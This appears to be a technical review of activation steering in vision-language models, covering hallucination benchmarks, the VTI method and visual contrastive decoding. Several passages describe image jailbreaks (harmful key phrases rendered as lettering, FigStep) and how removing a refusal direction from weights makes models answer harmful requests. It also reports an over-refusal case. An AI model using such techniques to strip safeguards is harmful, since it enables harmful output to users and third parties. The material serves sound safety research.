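# Contrastive activation steering of vision-language models against hallucination and image jailbreaks

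## Vision-language models, steering vectors and the tests used to judge them

A vision-language model is a language model joined to an image encoder. It takes images and text as input and produces text, such as captions, answers to questions about a photograph, or the text of a scanned form. Much research has tried to fix two faults of these models. In object hallucination, a model names an object that is not in the image or confirms that it is there. In an image jailbreak, an image, with or without text, gets a model to answer a harmful request that it would otherwise refuse.

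Contrastive activation steering is one family of repairs that changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights. Researchers run the model on two sets of examples that differ in one respect, such as accurate captions and captions with invented objects, and measure how the activations differ between the sets. The direction of that difference is called a steering vector, and researchers shift the activations along it on every new input.

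Steering competes with methods that need fewer resources. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to control models at run time, covers steering alongside prompting and decoding algorithms, which change how a model picks its next word. The simplest such algorithm, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable next word. Contrastive decoding, the usual alternative to steering in work on hallucination, compares the model's predictions for the real input with those for a degraded one, such as a blurred image, and favours words that the real input makes more likely.

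### How an image reaches the language model

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a vector of a few thousand numbers. Images must be converted to the same form. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes the parts that do this in LLaVA, an open model used throughout this literature. The encoder, a pretrained network called CLIP, cuts the picture into squares 14 pixels wide and outputs one vector per square, so a picture of 336 by 336 pixels becomes 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. A projector, here a single matrix multiplication, converts each vector to the length the language model uses for tokens. The language backbone, a pretrained text-only model (Vicuna in LLaVA's case), then processes the image and text vectors as one sequence and generates the answer one token at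 a time, which is why some papers call it the decoder.

The order of training matters for both hallucination and image jailbreaks. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) describe three stages in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. The encoder and the backbone first train separately, each on its own large data set. Training on captioned pictures then aligns the two, and a final round teaches the model to follow instructions about images. The joint training uses relatively little data. Sun and colleagues point out that LLaVA's instruction training used about 150,000 synthetic image dialogues, while the text-only Flan collection has more than 100 million examples. A text-only GPT-4 wrote those dialogues from captions and object positions, without access to the pictures, and some of the dialogues mention things that are not in the pictures.

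So the backbone has strong word associations from text and only a thin connection to the image. When it describes a dining table, "chair" is a likely next word whether or not the image contains one. Li and colleagues found that 42% to 55% of the invented objects in captions from four models were among the ten most common objects in MSCOCO, the photograph collection behind most of the training dialogues. In pictures with a dining table, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear alongside one. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) attribute hallucination more to the encoder, whose output can be unstable under small changes to the picture. Their method, visual and textual intervention, steers both the encoder and the backbone. The two accounts are compatible, because the backbone will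 rely most on its text associations where the image vectors are unreliable.

Refusals have a different weakness. The backbone learned to refuse from text, but when the harmful part of a request is in the picture, it reaches the backbone as projector output. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MM-SafetyBench*, suggest that the projector is usually trained on data with no safety examples. When they gave LLaVA-1.5 harmful questions with an unrelated picture, it answered about 5.1% of those on illegal activity and 2.3% of those on hate speech. The rates rose sharply when the picture was related to the question. This fits their suggestion but doesn't isolate the projector as the cause. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, later found an image-induced shift in such models. When an image carries part of the request, the model's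 internal state moves towards the region where harmless text requests lie.

### Activations, and how to get a direction from them

The backbone is a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one vector per token, and that vector is the activation. Write $x^{(l)}$ for the activation of a token at the start of layer $l$. Each layer computes an update and adds it on:

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

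The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part works on one token at a time. Steering relies on layers adding to the vector instead of replacing it. Anything a researcher adds at layer 15 is still in the sum at layer 16 and can influence every later computation.

To find a direction one needs contrasting examples. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Their recipe is the difference in means, the average activation on one set minus the average on the other:

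$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t)$$

The method yields one such candidate vector for each combination of layer and the prompt's final token positions. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that did best on 32 further examples of each kind. It had to suppress refusal when they removed it, cause refusal when they added it, and have little other effect on the model.

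The other common recipe needs matched pairs, such as one prompt with an honest and a dishonest instruction attached. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, take the difference $d_i$ within each pair and compute the first principal component of these differences, the unit vector $w$ along which they vary most:

$$w = \arg\max_{\|w\|=1} \sum_i \big(w \cdot (d_i - \bar d)\big)^2$$

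Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean $\bar d$, which can remove the direction that the differences share. Suppose two pairs give differences of (3,1) and (3,−1), which share a horizontal direction. Subtracting their mean, (3,0), leaves (0,1) and (0,−1), so the first component is vertical. For behaviours such as honesty, Zou, Phan and colleagues therefore flip the sign of every other difference before the calculation. With (−3,−1) and (3,−1), the mean is (0,−1), the remainders are (−3,0) and (3,0), and the first component is horizontal. Unlike a difference in means, this component has no natural sign or length. A few labelled examples can settle which end means "honest", and the experimenter has to choose the strength.

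With a direction in hand, the simplest move is to add it, scaled by a strength $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

The alternative is to project it out, which deletes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. With $\hat r$ for $r$ scaled to length one:

$$x' = x - \hat r(\hat r^{\mathsf T} x)$$

In a two-dimensional example, harmful prompts have an average activation of (5,1) and harmless ones (2,1), so the difference in means is (3,0) and $\hat r$ is (1,0). A new prompt has the activation (2,3). Adding half the difference vector moves it to (3.5,3), which is halfway between the harmless and harmful averages on the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Projecting the direction out instead gives (0,3). Harmless prompts average 2 on the first coordinate, so projection has moved this prompt to a value where neither set normally lies. Projection prevents the model from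 using the direction, but it does not move a harmful prompt to the harmless average, and it also changes the activations of harmless prompts.

Researchers also have to choose where to intervene. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at every token but at only one layer. When they project it out, they do so at every layer, because later layers could otherwise add the direction back.

Adding a large enough vector to a model's activations will change what the model writes, whatever the vector's direction. A good experiment therefore includes a random-direction control, which applies the same intervention with a random vector of equal size. If the random vector works as well as the chosen one, the contrast examples did not contribute to the effect.

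### Origins in text-only models

Steering vectors predate the vision-language work. Wang and colleagues trace them to experiments that extracted vectors from language models and added them back to control the output, and to Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts a limited number of a model's attention heads towards truthful answers. *Representation Engineering* broadened the approach in 2023, mainly on text-only models. Zou, Phan and colleagues typically needed between 5 and 128 examples to find a direction for a concept such as truthfulness or harmlessness, and they raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points over the standard way of scoring answers. They also warned that a direction that tracks a concept such as truthfulness very well may still have no effect when added to the model.

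Most safety steering builds on a result from Arditi and colleagues. In 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, they found a refusal direction, a vector along which activations differ between refusing and complying. Projecting it out of the activations made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous. Such over-refusal is a constant risk of every steering defence. The edit can also be made permanent by removing the direction from the weight matrices that write to the activations, which has the same effect as projecting it out during each run.

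*Refusal in Language Models* used one refusal vector per model, but later work found more than one relevant direction. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, reviews two such studies. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can mediate refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, and showed that a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. A vector computed from harmful and harmless prompts may therefore capture recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or a mix of the two, and the formula alone isn't enough to determine which.

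### Measuring hallucination

The most used test is POPE, from Li and colleagues. It consists of questions such as "Is there a car in the image?", half with the answer yes and half no. The usual version has three settings, each with six questions for each of 500 MSCOCO photographs, or 3,000 in total. The settings differ in how the absent objects are chosen. The random setting uses any absent objects, the popular setting uses the absent objects that are most common in the collection, and the adversarial setting uses the absent objects that most often appear with those in the picture. Some papers use a larger set of 27,000 questions, with images from MSCOCO, A-OKVQA and GQA, as *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) explains.

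POPE scores are reported as accuracy and as F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects that the model affirms). F1 can make a model look better than it is, because a model that always answers yes has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. Li and colleagues measured almost the same F1, 66.68%, for MultiModal-GPT, whose accuracy was 50.03%. For a model like that, a vector that only made "no" more likely would appear to reduce hallucination.

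Some of POPE's labels are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-label all 500 images. Of the questions labelled "yes", 9.3% were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous; typical errors were a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and parsley labelled as broccoli. Of the "no" questions, 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. Since the halves are equal in size, about 5.5% of all the labels are plainly wrong, which is more than the margin between many competing methods. Correcting the labels changed the ranking by F1. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first of 17 models to tenth, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. In *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a faster way of running models that examine an image in several steps, the quick single-view mode got 234 answers wrong on POPE. The corrected labels made 137 of these right and removed 41 as ambiguous, so about three quarters of the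 apparent errors were problems with the test.

POPE also leaves out free description, where invented objects do the most damage. CHAIR, a captioning metric from 2018, covers that. It compares the objects in a caption with the annotated objects in the picture and yields two numbers:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{false object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a false object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

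If one caption mentions four objects, one of them false, and a second mentions six real ones, CHAIR_I is 10% and CHAIR_S is 50%. CHAIR_S rises almost automatically with caption length, because a longer caption has more chances to include a false object. When Li and colleagues changed the instruction from a "short caption" to a "brief description", LLaVA's captions became about two fifths longer, its CHAIR_S rose from 32.7% to 62.7%, and it swapped ranks with MultiModal-GPT on CHAIR_I. A steering method can lower CHAIR by making the model say less, so the scores mean little unless caption length or recall is also reported. CHAIR also depends on hand-written rules for matching words to objects, and on the same MSCOCO annotations in which Neuhaus and Hein found errors.

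MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, tests more than whether objects are present. Its 96 open questions cover eight types, including counting, colour and shape, spatial relations, and things that are not in the picture. A text-only GPT-4 grades each answer against a human-written one and a list of what the image contains. It agreed with human judges in 94% of cases on two models, but because it doesn't see the image, it can't credit a true detail that the reference answer omits. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score high. They also chose the questions because an early LLaVA model got them wrong. With only 96 questions, a single answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point.

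### Measuring resistance to image jailbreaks

Safety tests report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing. This rate depends on how outputs are classified. One method searches the output for refusal phrases like "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues used it but noted that it doesn't detect whether the rest of the text is harmful, or even coherent, so they added a second model, Llama Guard 2, to judge the content. This matters for steering because steering too strongly can make a model's output incoherent. Phrase matching would count incoherent output as a successful attack, while a harm classifier would probably count it as safe. The rate also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. With the refusal direction removed from its weights, Llama-2 7B had an attack success rate of 22.6% with its default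 system prompt and 79.9% without it.

MM-SafetyBench is the usual test set for image jailbreaks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios. They picked out the key phrase in each question and made three pictures from it: one from an image generator, one with the phrase in black letters on white, and one with both. The text refers to the picture instead of using the key phrase, for example by asking for steps to make "this product". The full set has 5,040 pairs of text and image.

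The averages over all 13 scenarios need care. Five of the scenarios are political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice, and LLaVA-1.5-7B already answered 79% to 95% of those questions with no image at all. Liu, Zhu and colleagues themselves describe the key phrases in the advice questions as typically harmless. Splitting their results for this model gives a clearer view:

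| Average attack success rate, LLaVA-1.5-7B | All 13 scenarios | Advice and politics (5) | The other 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 41.0% | 88.4% | 11.4% |
| Generated picture | 45.4% | 92.2% | 16.1% |
| Phrase as lettering | 71.5% | 97.6% | 55.2% |
| Picture and lettering | 72.1% | 98.6% | 55.6% |

In the eight scenarios that most people would call harmful, such as fraud and malware, the attack multiplies the success rate by almost five, a much larger effect than the overall average suggests. Nearly all of the increase comes from the lettering, and the generated pictures add under five points. A defence could also improve its overall score considerably by refusing questions about pensions. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found that a plain safety prompt telling the model to reject malicious questions cut attack success significantly, so a steering defence should have to outperform both that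 prompt and the undefended model.

FigStep is a narrower attack that also uses text in images. Zou, Kang and colleagues describe this text as designed to draw out a step-by-step response. A model that reads text in images badly will resist FigStep without being any safer, and resisting FigStep is little evidence that a model can resist images whose pixels an attacker has tuned by optimisation. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that existing benchmarks reduce safety to one-dimensional scores. Their own benchmark also records how severe the potential harm is and how well each part of the input hides it.

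### Visual errors in late 2026

POPE is nearly saturated. By 2025, Neuhaus and Hein found that many open models scored above 90% on both present and absent objects. Models still make visual mistakes, though. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed across repeated runs and all the variants of a family. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. These rates don't apply to everyday use, because every family was based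 on a prompt that at least one of five recent models had failed.

Other tests from the same autumn also point to problems with perception. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which covers intuitive judgements about scenes, 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models came from perception, and misidentifying an object, a person or a role accounted for 20% of all failures. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that all eight models tested before GPT-6 Astra was added failed on the same 16% of its 2,876 items, and that counting was by far the worst category. Models now outperform people on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about which objects are closer or further left, against 87.2% for people, though the model and the people answered different subsets. The remaining failures vary by task, and many are not the simple invention of objects that POPE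 and CHAIR were built to detect.

Outsiders can't easily find out whether steering would help with these remaining errors. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which companies that sell models through an interface don't normally give, so the published tests use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Many of the tested models are old. Liu, Ye and colleagues tested visual and textual intervention on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, and Zou, Kang and colleagues studied the image-induced shift in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, all models from 2023.

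## Visual and textual intervention: steering both halves of the model against hallucination

Visual and textual intervention (VTI) adds one set of steering vectors to the image encoder and another to the language backbone. Liu and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2024. The conference version, *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Latent Space Steering* (Liu, Ye and Zou, 2025), corrected a formula, added a test of one design choice and changed some of the stated settings, but VTI's scores stayed the same.

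### Unstable image features

Faint noise or a few missing patches don't change what a picture shows, so they should barely change the encoder's output. Liu and colleagues perturbed images 50 times, with Gaussian noise or random masks, and measured how much each visual feature varied. Most barely changed, but about 15% varied strongly, and the method starts from this observation.

Liu and colleagues then averaged the features over many perturbed copies of a picture and had the model caption the picture from the average. They used either Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.001 or 0.01, or masks with a ratio of 0.1 or 0.3. With both kinds of noise, CHAIR_S, the share of captions with an invented object, fell as the number of copies grew. Noise without averaging tended to raise CHAIR_S, so the benefit comes from the averaging.

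Liu and colleagues conclude that the unstable features are closely tied to hallucination, but their experiment supports a weaker claim. Averaging changes every feature, including the stable 85%, and they don't report whether the model invents more objects for the pictures whose features are least stable.

Averaging is also a poor fix in practice, because every new picture needs dozens of passes through the encoder and detail gets lost. A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the encoder's features, reached only about 62% accuracy on averaged features when classifying images from ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. VTI tries to keep the benefit of averaging without these drawbacks. It works out once how averaging changes the activations, then adds that change to the activations for every new picture.

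### The visual vector

Write $h^{v}_{l,t}$ for the encoder's activation at layer $l$ and position $t$ when the input is picture $v$. Liu and colleagues make $m = 50$ copies of the picture, each with a different random mask $C_i$, and average the activations:

$$\bar h^{v}_{l,t} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h^{C_i(v)}_{l,t}, \qquad \Delta^{v}_{l,t} = \bar h^{v}_{l,t} - h^{v}_{l,t}$$

The preprint's formula lacks the division by $m$, without which the sum would be about 50 times too large.

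The difference $\Delta^{v}$ still depends heavily on the picture. For a photograph of a dog, much of it will concern the dog. To keep only what averaging does in general, they compute the difference for about 50 pictures from MSCOCO, stack the results into a matrix and take its first principal direction, $d^{\text{vision}}_{l,t}$. While the model runs, they add this direction with strength $\alpha$ at every layer and every position of the encoder:

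$$h^{v}_{l,t} := h^{v}_{l,t} + \alpha \, d^{\text{vision}}_{l,t}$$

Each layer and position has its own direction, so the top left corner of a picture gets a different vector from the centre. Computing them all takes 51 encoder passes for each of the 50 pictures, or 2,550 in total. After that, steering a new picture requires only some additions.

Liu and colleagues don't explain how they chose the sign of this direction, or whether they subtracted the mean before computing it. In the conference version's comparison on MMHal-Bench, the unsteered model hallucinated in 61.5% of its answers. Steering with either the first principal component or three components lowered the rate to 51.0%, but a "simple average" lowered it only to 58.0%. If that phrase refers to the mean of the difference vectors, the plain difference in means achieved only a third of the improvement. The mean's length could be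 the reason, rather than its direction, since they don't mention adjusting the steering strength for length. The gap between 51.0% and 58.0% is also only about seven of the 96 questions.

### What a mask ratio of 0.99 means

Liu and colleagues describe the images as "mildly corrupted" in the main text, and in the preprint they mask "a few patches". In the appendix, they set the mask ratio for the visual vector to 0.99 but never define the ratio. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 patches, so 0.99 could mean that about six patches remain visible or that about six are masked.

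The first reading is more likely. In the noise experiment, the ratios of 0.1 and 0.3 appear beside two levels of Gaussian noise, and there a ratio presumably means the share of the image that is masked. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing It or Not?*, also read the method this way. As a baseline for their own steering method, they rebuilt VTI's random masking with 70% to 95% of the patches covered. On LLaVA-1.5, the resulting vectors lowered CHAIR_S from 20.2% to 18.8% with 70% covered and to 17.2% with 90%. They steered the backbone instead of the encoder, so we can't tell from their results what Liu and colleagues did. But evidently a vector computed from mostly masked images can reduce hallucination.

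The two readings give the vector different meanings. If each mask covers 99% of the patches, a given patch has a $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, chance of being covered in all 50 copies, so well over half of the picture never reaches the encoder. The average is then close to the encoder's response to a blank image, and $\Delta^{v}$ points from the original picture towards a nearly blank one. We could learn little about such a vector from the experiments with mild noise. If each mask instead covers 1% of the patches, the average stays close to the encoder's response to the original image, and the vector is the small stabilising correction that the diagnosis requires.

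Contrastive decoding in effect pushes the model away from its response to a degraded image. Oddly, if we take 0.99 literally, VTI's formula pushes the encoder towards that response. Both could still help, since contrastive decoding acts on word predictions and VTI's formula acts on image features, but the difference means that the unexplained sign of the principal component matters.

### The textual vector

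To steer the backbone, Liu and colleagues needed pairs of captions, one accurate and one with invented content. They asked GPT-3.5 to list objects that often appear with those in an accurate description. LLaVA-1.5 then wrote a new description of the same picture that had to include one word from this list and one from a list of "uncertain objects". This method targets errors that come from word associations.

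The one published pair of captions describes a young man sitting on his luggage in a train or bus. The altered caption adds a water bottle for another passenger and says it is unclear what a man in front is doing or why he is smiling. It is also shorter, at about 80 words compared with about 130 for the accurate caption. If the other pairs are similar, the difference between the two sets reflects length and hedging as well as invented objects.

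For each pair, with accurate caption $x_i$, altered caption $\tilde x_i$ and picture $v_i$, the difference is

$$\Delta^{x_i,v_i}_{l} = h^{x_i,v_i}_{l} - h^{\tilde x_i,v_i}_{l}$$

Here $h$ is the backbone's activation at the caption's last token, the only one whose activation can depend on the whole caption. VTI takes the first principal direction over all pairs as $d^{\text{text}}_{l}$ and adds it with strength $\beta$ for every token at every layer of the backbone.

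VTI computes its textual vector with the image in the input for both captions. VTI's success therefore doesn't show whether a vector computed only from text works on images (cross-modal transfer).

### Choosing the strengths

Liu and colleagues searched 100 combinations of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, with ten values for each from 0.1 to 1.0. For captions, they used 0.4 when steering only one half of the model. For steering both halves, the preprint lists $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.4$, while the conference version lists 0.4 for both with identical scores, so at least one must be a mistake. They set both strengths to 0.9 for MMHal-Bench, and the preprint gives the same values for POPE. They call the method task-agnostic, and the vectors do stay fixed across tasks, but the strength roughly doubles between captions and questions.

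They don't say which data they used to choose these values. If they used the test questions, the scores overstate how well VTI would do on new ones. This is less of a worry for captions, where they chose strengths that kept the captions similar in length, even though stronger steering would have scored better. In the conference version, CHAIR_S falls from 57.4% without steering to 21.8% with both strengths at 0.8. They don't explain why the starting point is higher than the 51.0% in their main results. They also give no caption lengths or recall for these runs, so part of the drop could come from shorter or broken captions.

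### Results

For the caption test, the models described 500 MSCOCO photographs in detail. The baseline was beam search, a decoding method that tracks several candidate sentences and picks the most probable one. Recall is the share of objects in the picture that the caption mentions.

| Model and method | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, unsteered | 51.0 | 15.2 | 75.2 | 102.2 |
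| Visual vector only | 43.2 | 12.7 | 78.6 | 93.4 |
| Textual vector only | 41.0 | 12.9 | 78.3 | 92.2 |
| Both (VTI) | 35.8 | 11.1 | 76.8 | 93.8 |
| InstructBLIP, unsteered | 54.0 | 18.1 | 71.1 | 115.3 |
| Visual vector only | 49.1 | 12.1 | 72.5 | 104.2 |
| Textual vector only | 48.7 | 14.2 | 72.1 | 98.7 |
| Both (VTI) | 43.4 | 11.8 | 70.1 | 105.8 |

(In the appendix, Liu and colleagues give a limit of 64 tokens per caption. The average lengths rule that out, so the limit of 512 that accompanies the results must be the right one.)

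On LLaVA-1.5, the number of captions with an invented object fell from 255 to 179 out of 500. The margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, so a 15-point drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Visual contrastive decoding, the main competing method, left CHAIR_S (the share of captions with an invented object) at 51.0%.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the visual vector works better on CHAIR_I and the textual vector on CHAIR_S. On LLaVA-1.5 the differences are 0.2 and 2.2 points, too small to rely on. InstructBLIP supports the claim somewhat more, with a CHAIR_I of 12.1% for the visual vector and 14.2% for the textual one. The better argument for using both vectors is that their combined effect is close to the sum of their separate effects. On LLaVA-1.5, the visual vector lowers CHAIR_S by 7.8 points, the textual vector by 10.0, and both together by 15.2. On InstructBLIP,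 the reductions are 4.9, 5.3 and 10.6 points.

On POPE, VTI raised the accuracy and F1 of all three models that Liu and colleagues tested. The last column below, calculated from their full results, is a check on whether the models merely changed how readily they answer "yes". It shows the share of absent objects that each model wrongly affirms, averaged over the three POPE settings. Present and absent objects each make up half of the questions, so accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two halves, and the share wrongly affirmed is $1 + \text{recall} - 2 \times \text{accuracy}$.

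| Model, unsteered → VTI | Accuracy | F1 | Present objects affirmed | Absent objects affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.8 → 86.5 | 79.4 → 85.9 | 76.8 → 82.1 | 17.1 → 9.1 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.3 → 81.8 | 78.0 → 83.2 | 83.1 → 85.7 | 30.5 → 22.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 83.5 → 85.2 | 81.2 → 84.1 | 71.2 → 78.2 | 4.2 → 7.8 |

LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP improved on both halves. A vector that only made "no" more likely couldn't do that, because the model would then say "yes" to fewer of the objects that are present.

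VTI affected Qwen-VL differently, making it say "yes" more often to present and absent objects alike. Accuracy rose because the unsteered model had missed so many real objects, but the rate of object hallucination nearly doubled. It rose in all three settings, most sharply in the popular one, from 2.9% to 6.7%. Liu and colleagues present the Qwen-VL result as a reduction in hallucination, but their precision figures contradict this. Errors in POPE's labels may account for part of the rise, though few of the "no" labels are wrong.

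Liu and colleagues ran MMHal-Bench only with LLaVA-1.5. The hallucination rate fell from 0.62 to 0.51, or from 59 of 96 answers to 49. That difference could be chance if the two sets of answers were independent. Both sets come from the same questions, so a paired test might be more decisive, but the researchers don't report one. The increase in the average grade, from 1.99 to 2.90 on GPT-4's scale of 0 to 6, is more persuasive, and the grade rose in all eight question types.

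Evasive answers can't explain that rise. An uninformative answer without hallucinations gets a 3, so if ten answers had gone from the bottom grade to a 3, the average would have risen by about 0.3, not 0.9. Liu and colleagues also say that the visual vector helps more with attributes and comparisons, and the textual vector more with counting and with questions about things that aren't in the image. Each question type has only 12 questions, so this is a guess at best.

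There is less evidence for other models and other kinds of images. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen-VL only on POPE. They computed the vectors from photographs in MSCOCO, the collection that CHAIR and POPE also use. They did not test general ability, so they would have missed a loss of skill at, say, reading text in images.

### Does VTI work for the stated reason?

Liu and colleagues offer three measurements to support their explanation. The first is of attention, the weights that determine how much each new token draws on earlier ones. With the textual vector added, the model gave less weight to earlier text and more to the image as it generated words, which fits the idea that the unsteered model relies too heavily on its own words. These two changes aren't independent, though, because a token's attention weights add up to one. They also don't show that the model made better use of the information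 it drew from the image.

To test the visual vector, they perturbed images in five ways, including blurring, brightness changes and elastic distortion, with 100 perturbations each. In every case, the encoder's features varied less with steering than without it. The vector may stabilise the features, but the result could also have a simpler explanation.

Adding the same vector to every perturbed copy can't reduce the variance by itself, because the variance of $x + c$ is the variance of $x$. The reduction has to happen in later layers, possibly through normalisation, in which networks like CLIP rescale activations to a standard size. For example, the activations (1,0) and (0,1) both have length one and are 1.41 apart. Adding (10,10) to both and rescaling the results to length one shrinks the distance to less than 0.1. A large vector in almost any direction would have much the same effect,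 so we would expect lower variance if VTI's explanation is right, but also if the added vector is merely large.

The linear probe tests whether steering destroys information. Steering reduced the features' variance but left the probe's accuracy roughly unchanged, whereas simple averaging lowered accuracy to 62%. The visual vector therefore clearly preserves more information than averaging does. However, the probe predicts ImageNet classes, which mostly describe the main object in a photograph, and many hallucinated objects are small or in the background.

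VTI also shortened LLaVA-1.5's captions by about 8%, which tends to lower CHAIR_S by itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction*, think VTI works by shortening captions. They found that stronger steering lowered CHAIR_S but made captions progressively shorter. They also held the caption text fixed and compared the score of the end-of-output token with that of the highest-scoring alternative. VTI narrowed the gap at every step, which makes an early stop more likely.

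Steering shortens captions, but this is unlikely to fully explain the drop in hallucination at the strengths Liu and colleagues chose. Recall rose slightly, from 75.2% to 76.8%, so the shorter captions covered at least as many real objects. CHAIR_I, the proportion of object mentions that are false, doesn't automatically fall when captions shrink, but it fell from one false mention for every 5.6 true ones to one for every 8.0. Their results also allow a rough comparison at similar lengths. Captions from OPERA, a method that changes only the decoding, had an average length of 95.3 and a CHAIR_S of 47.0%, while VTI's had an average length of 93.8 and a CHAIR_S of 35.8%. Some of the gain may still come from leaving out the last sentence or two, if that is where the model invents most.

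A proper test would compare captions of the same length. Liu and colleagues plot CHAIR_S against length, but only for their own variants. In that plot, using both vectors allows longer captions than using one at a similar hallucination rate. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026), which tests a different method, gives the steered and unsteered models the same token limit. With a limit of 64 tokens, steering reduced CHAIR_S from 28.0% to 21.5%, but the steered captions were still shorter.

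The most serious omission is a random-direction control. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), random vectors had modest success at turning a "yes" into a "no" and a count of one into zero, though they needed larger strengths than purpose-made vectors. Apparently, damaging the model's representation is enough to produce those answers. Such damage could lower CHAIR and the number of false affirmations on POPE. But it doesn't easily explain why LLaVA-1.5 also recognised more of the objects that were present, which is the best evidence in the published results that VTI's directions matter.

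A random-vector control is easy to run. *Can Linguistic Reasoning Vectors Enhance Multimodal Reasoning Ability?* (2026) replaced the real vector at each steered layer with a random one scaled to the same length, and changed nothing else. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 66.6% on a set of reasoning tests without steering, 66.4% with the random vectors and 68.3% with the real ones. It would be useful to run this control on VTI separately in the encoder and the backbone, and to measure feature variance again as well as hallucination.

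Liu and colleagues also didn't compare VTI with a prompt. Their baselines are all decoding methods, so we can't tell from their results whether instructing the model to mention only what is clearly visible would have achieved part of the same reduction without steering.

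## Contrastive decoding re-tested: what steering has been compared with

Two re-tests found that visual contrastive decoding, VTI's main competitor, gets most of its gains from something other than better use of the image. A steering method that outperforms it may therefore have beaten only a weak baseline.

### Two passes and a subtraction

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*. They found that when noise is added to a photograph of a black banana, a model assigns less and less probability to "black" and favours "yellow" and "green", the colours that bananas usually have in text. Noise also made models invent more of the objects that are common in MSCOCO. The method therefore uses a noisy picture to expose the model's word associations, and then subtracts them.

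For every new word, the model runs once with the real picture $v$ and once with a noisy copy $v'$. Each run gives every word $y$ in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Visual contrastive decoding combines the two scores first:

$$\text{score}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y \mid v) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y \mid v')$$

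Leng and colleagues set $\alpha = 1$, so a word's combined score is twice its score with the real image, minus its score with the noisy one. This favors words that depend on the picture over words that score just as well without it.

The subtraction can also favour an absurd word if its score happens to be even lower with the noisy picture than with the real one. To guard against this, a plausibility cut-off removes every word whose probability, given the real picture, is less than $\beta$ times that of the most probable word, with $\beta = 0.1$.

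Here is an invented example with three candidates for the next word after "The banana is":

| Word | Score, real picture | Probability | Score, noisy picture | Combined score | Probability, no cut-off | Probability, with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 2.0 | 53.5% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 9.6% | 16.8% |
| black | 1.8 | 43.8% | 0.5 | 3.1 | 47.5% | 83.2% |
| wooden | −1.0 | 2.7% | −5.0 | 3.0 | 43.0% | 0% |

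The contrast moves "black" from second place to first. It would also have raised "wooden" from 2.7% to 43%, but the 5.35% cut-off (a tenth of 53.5%) excludes it.

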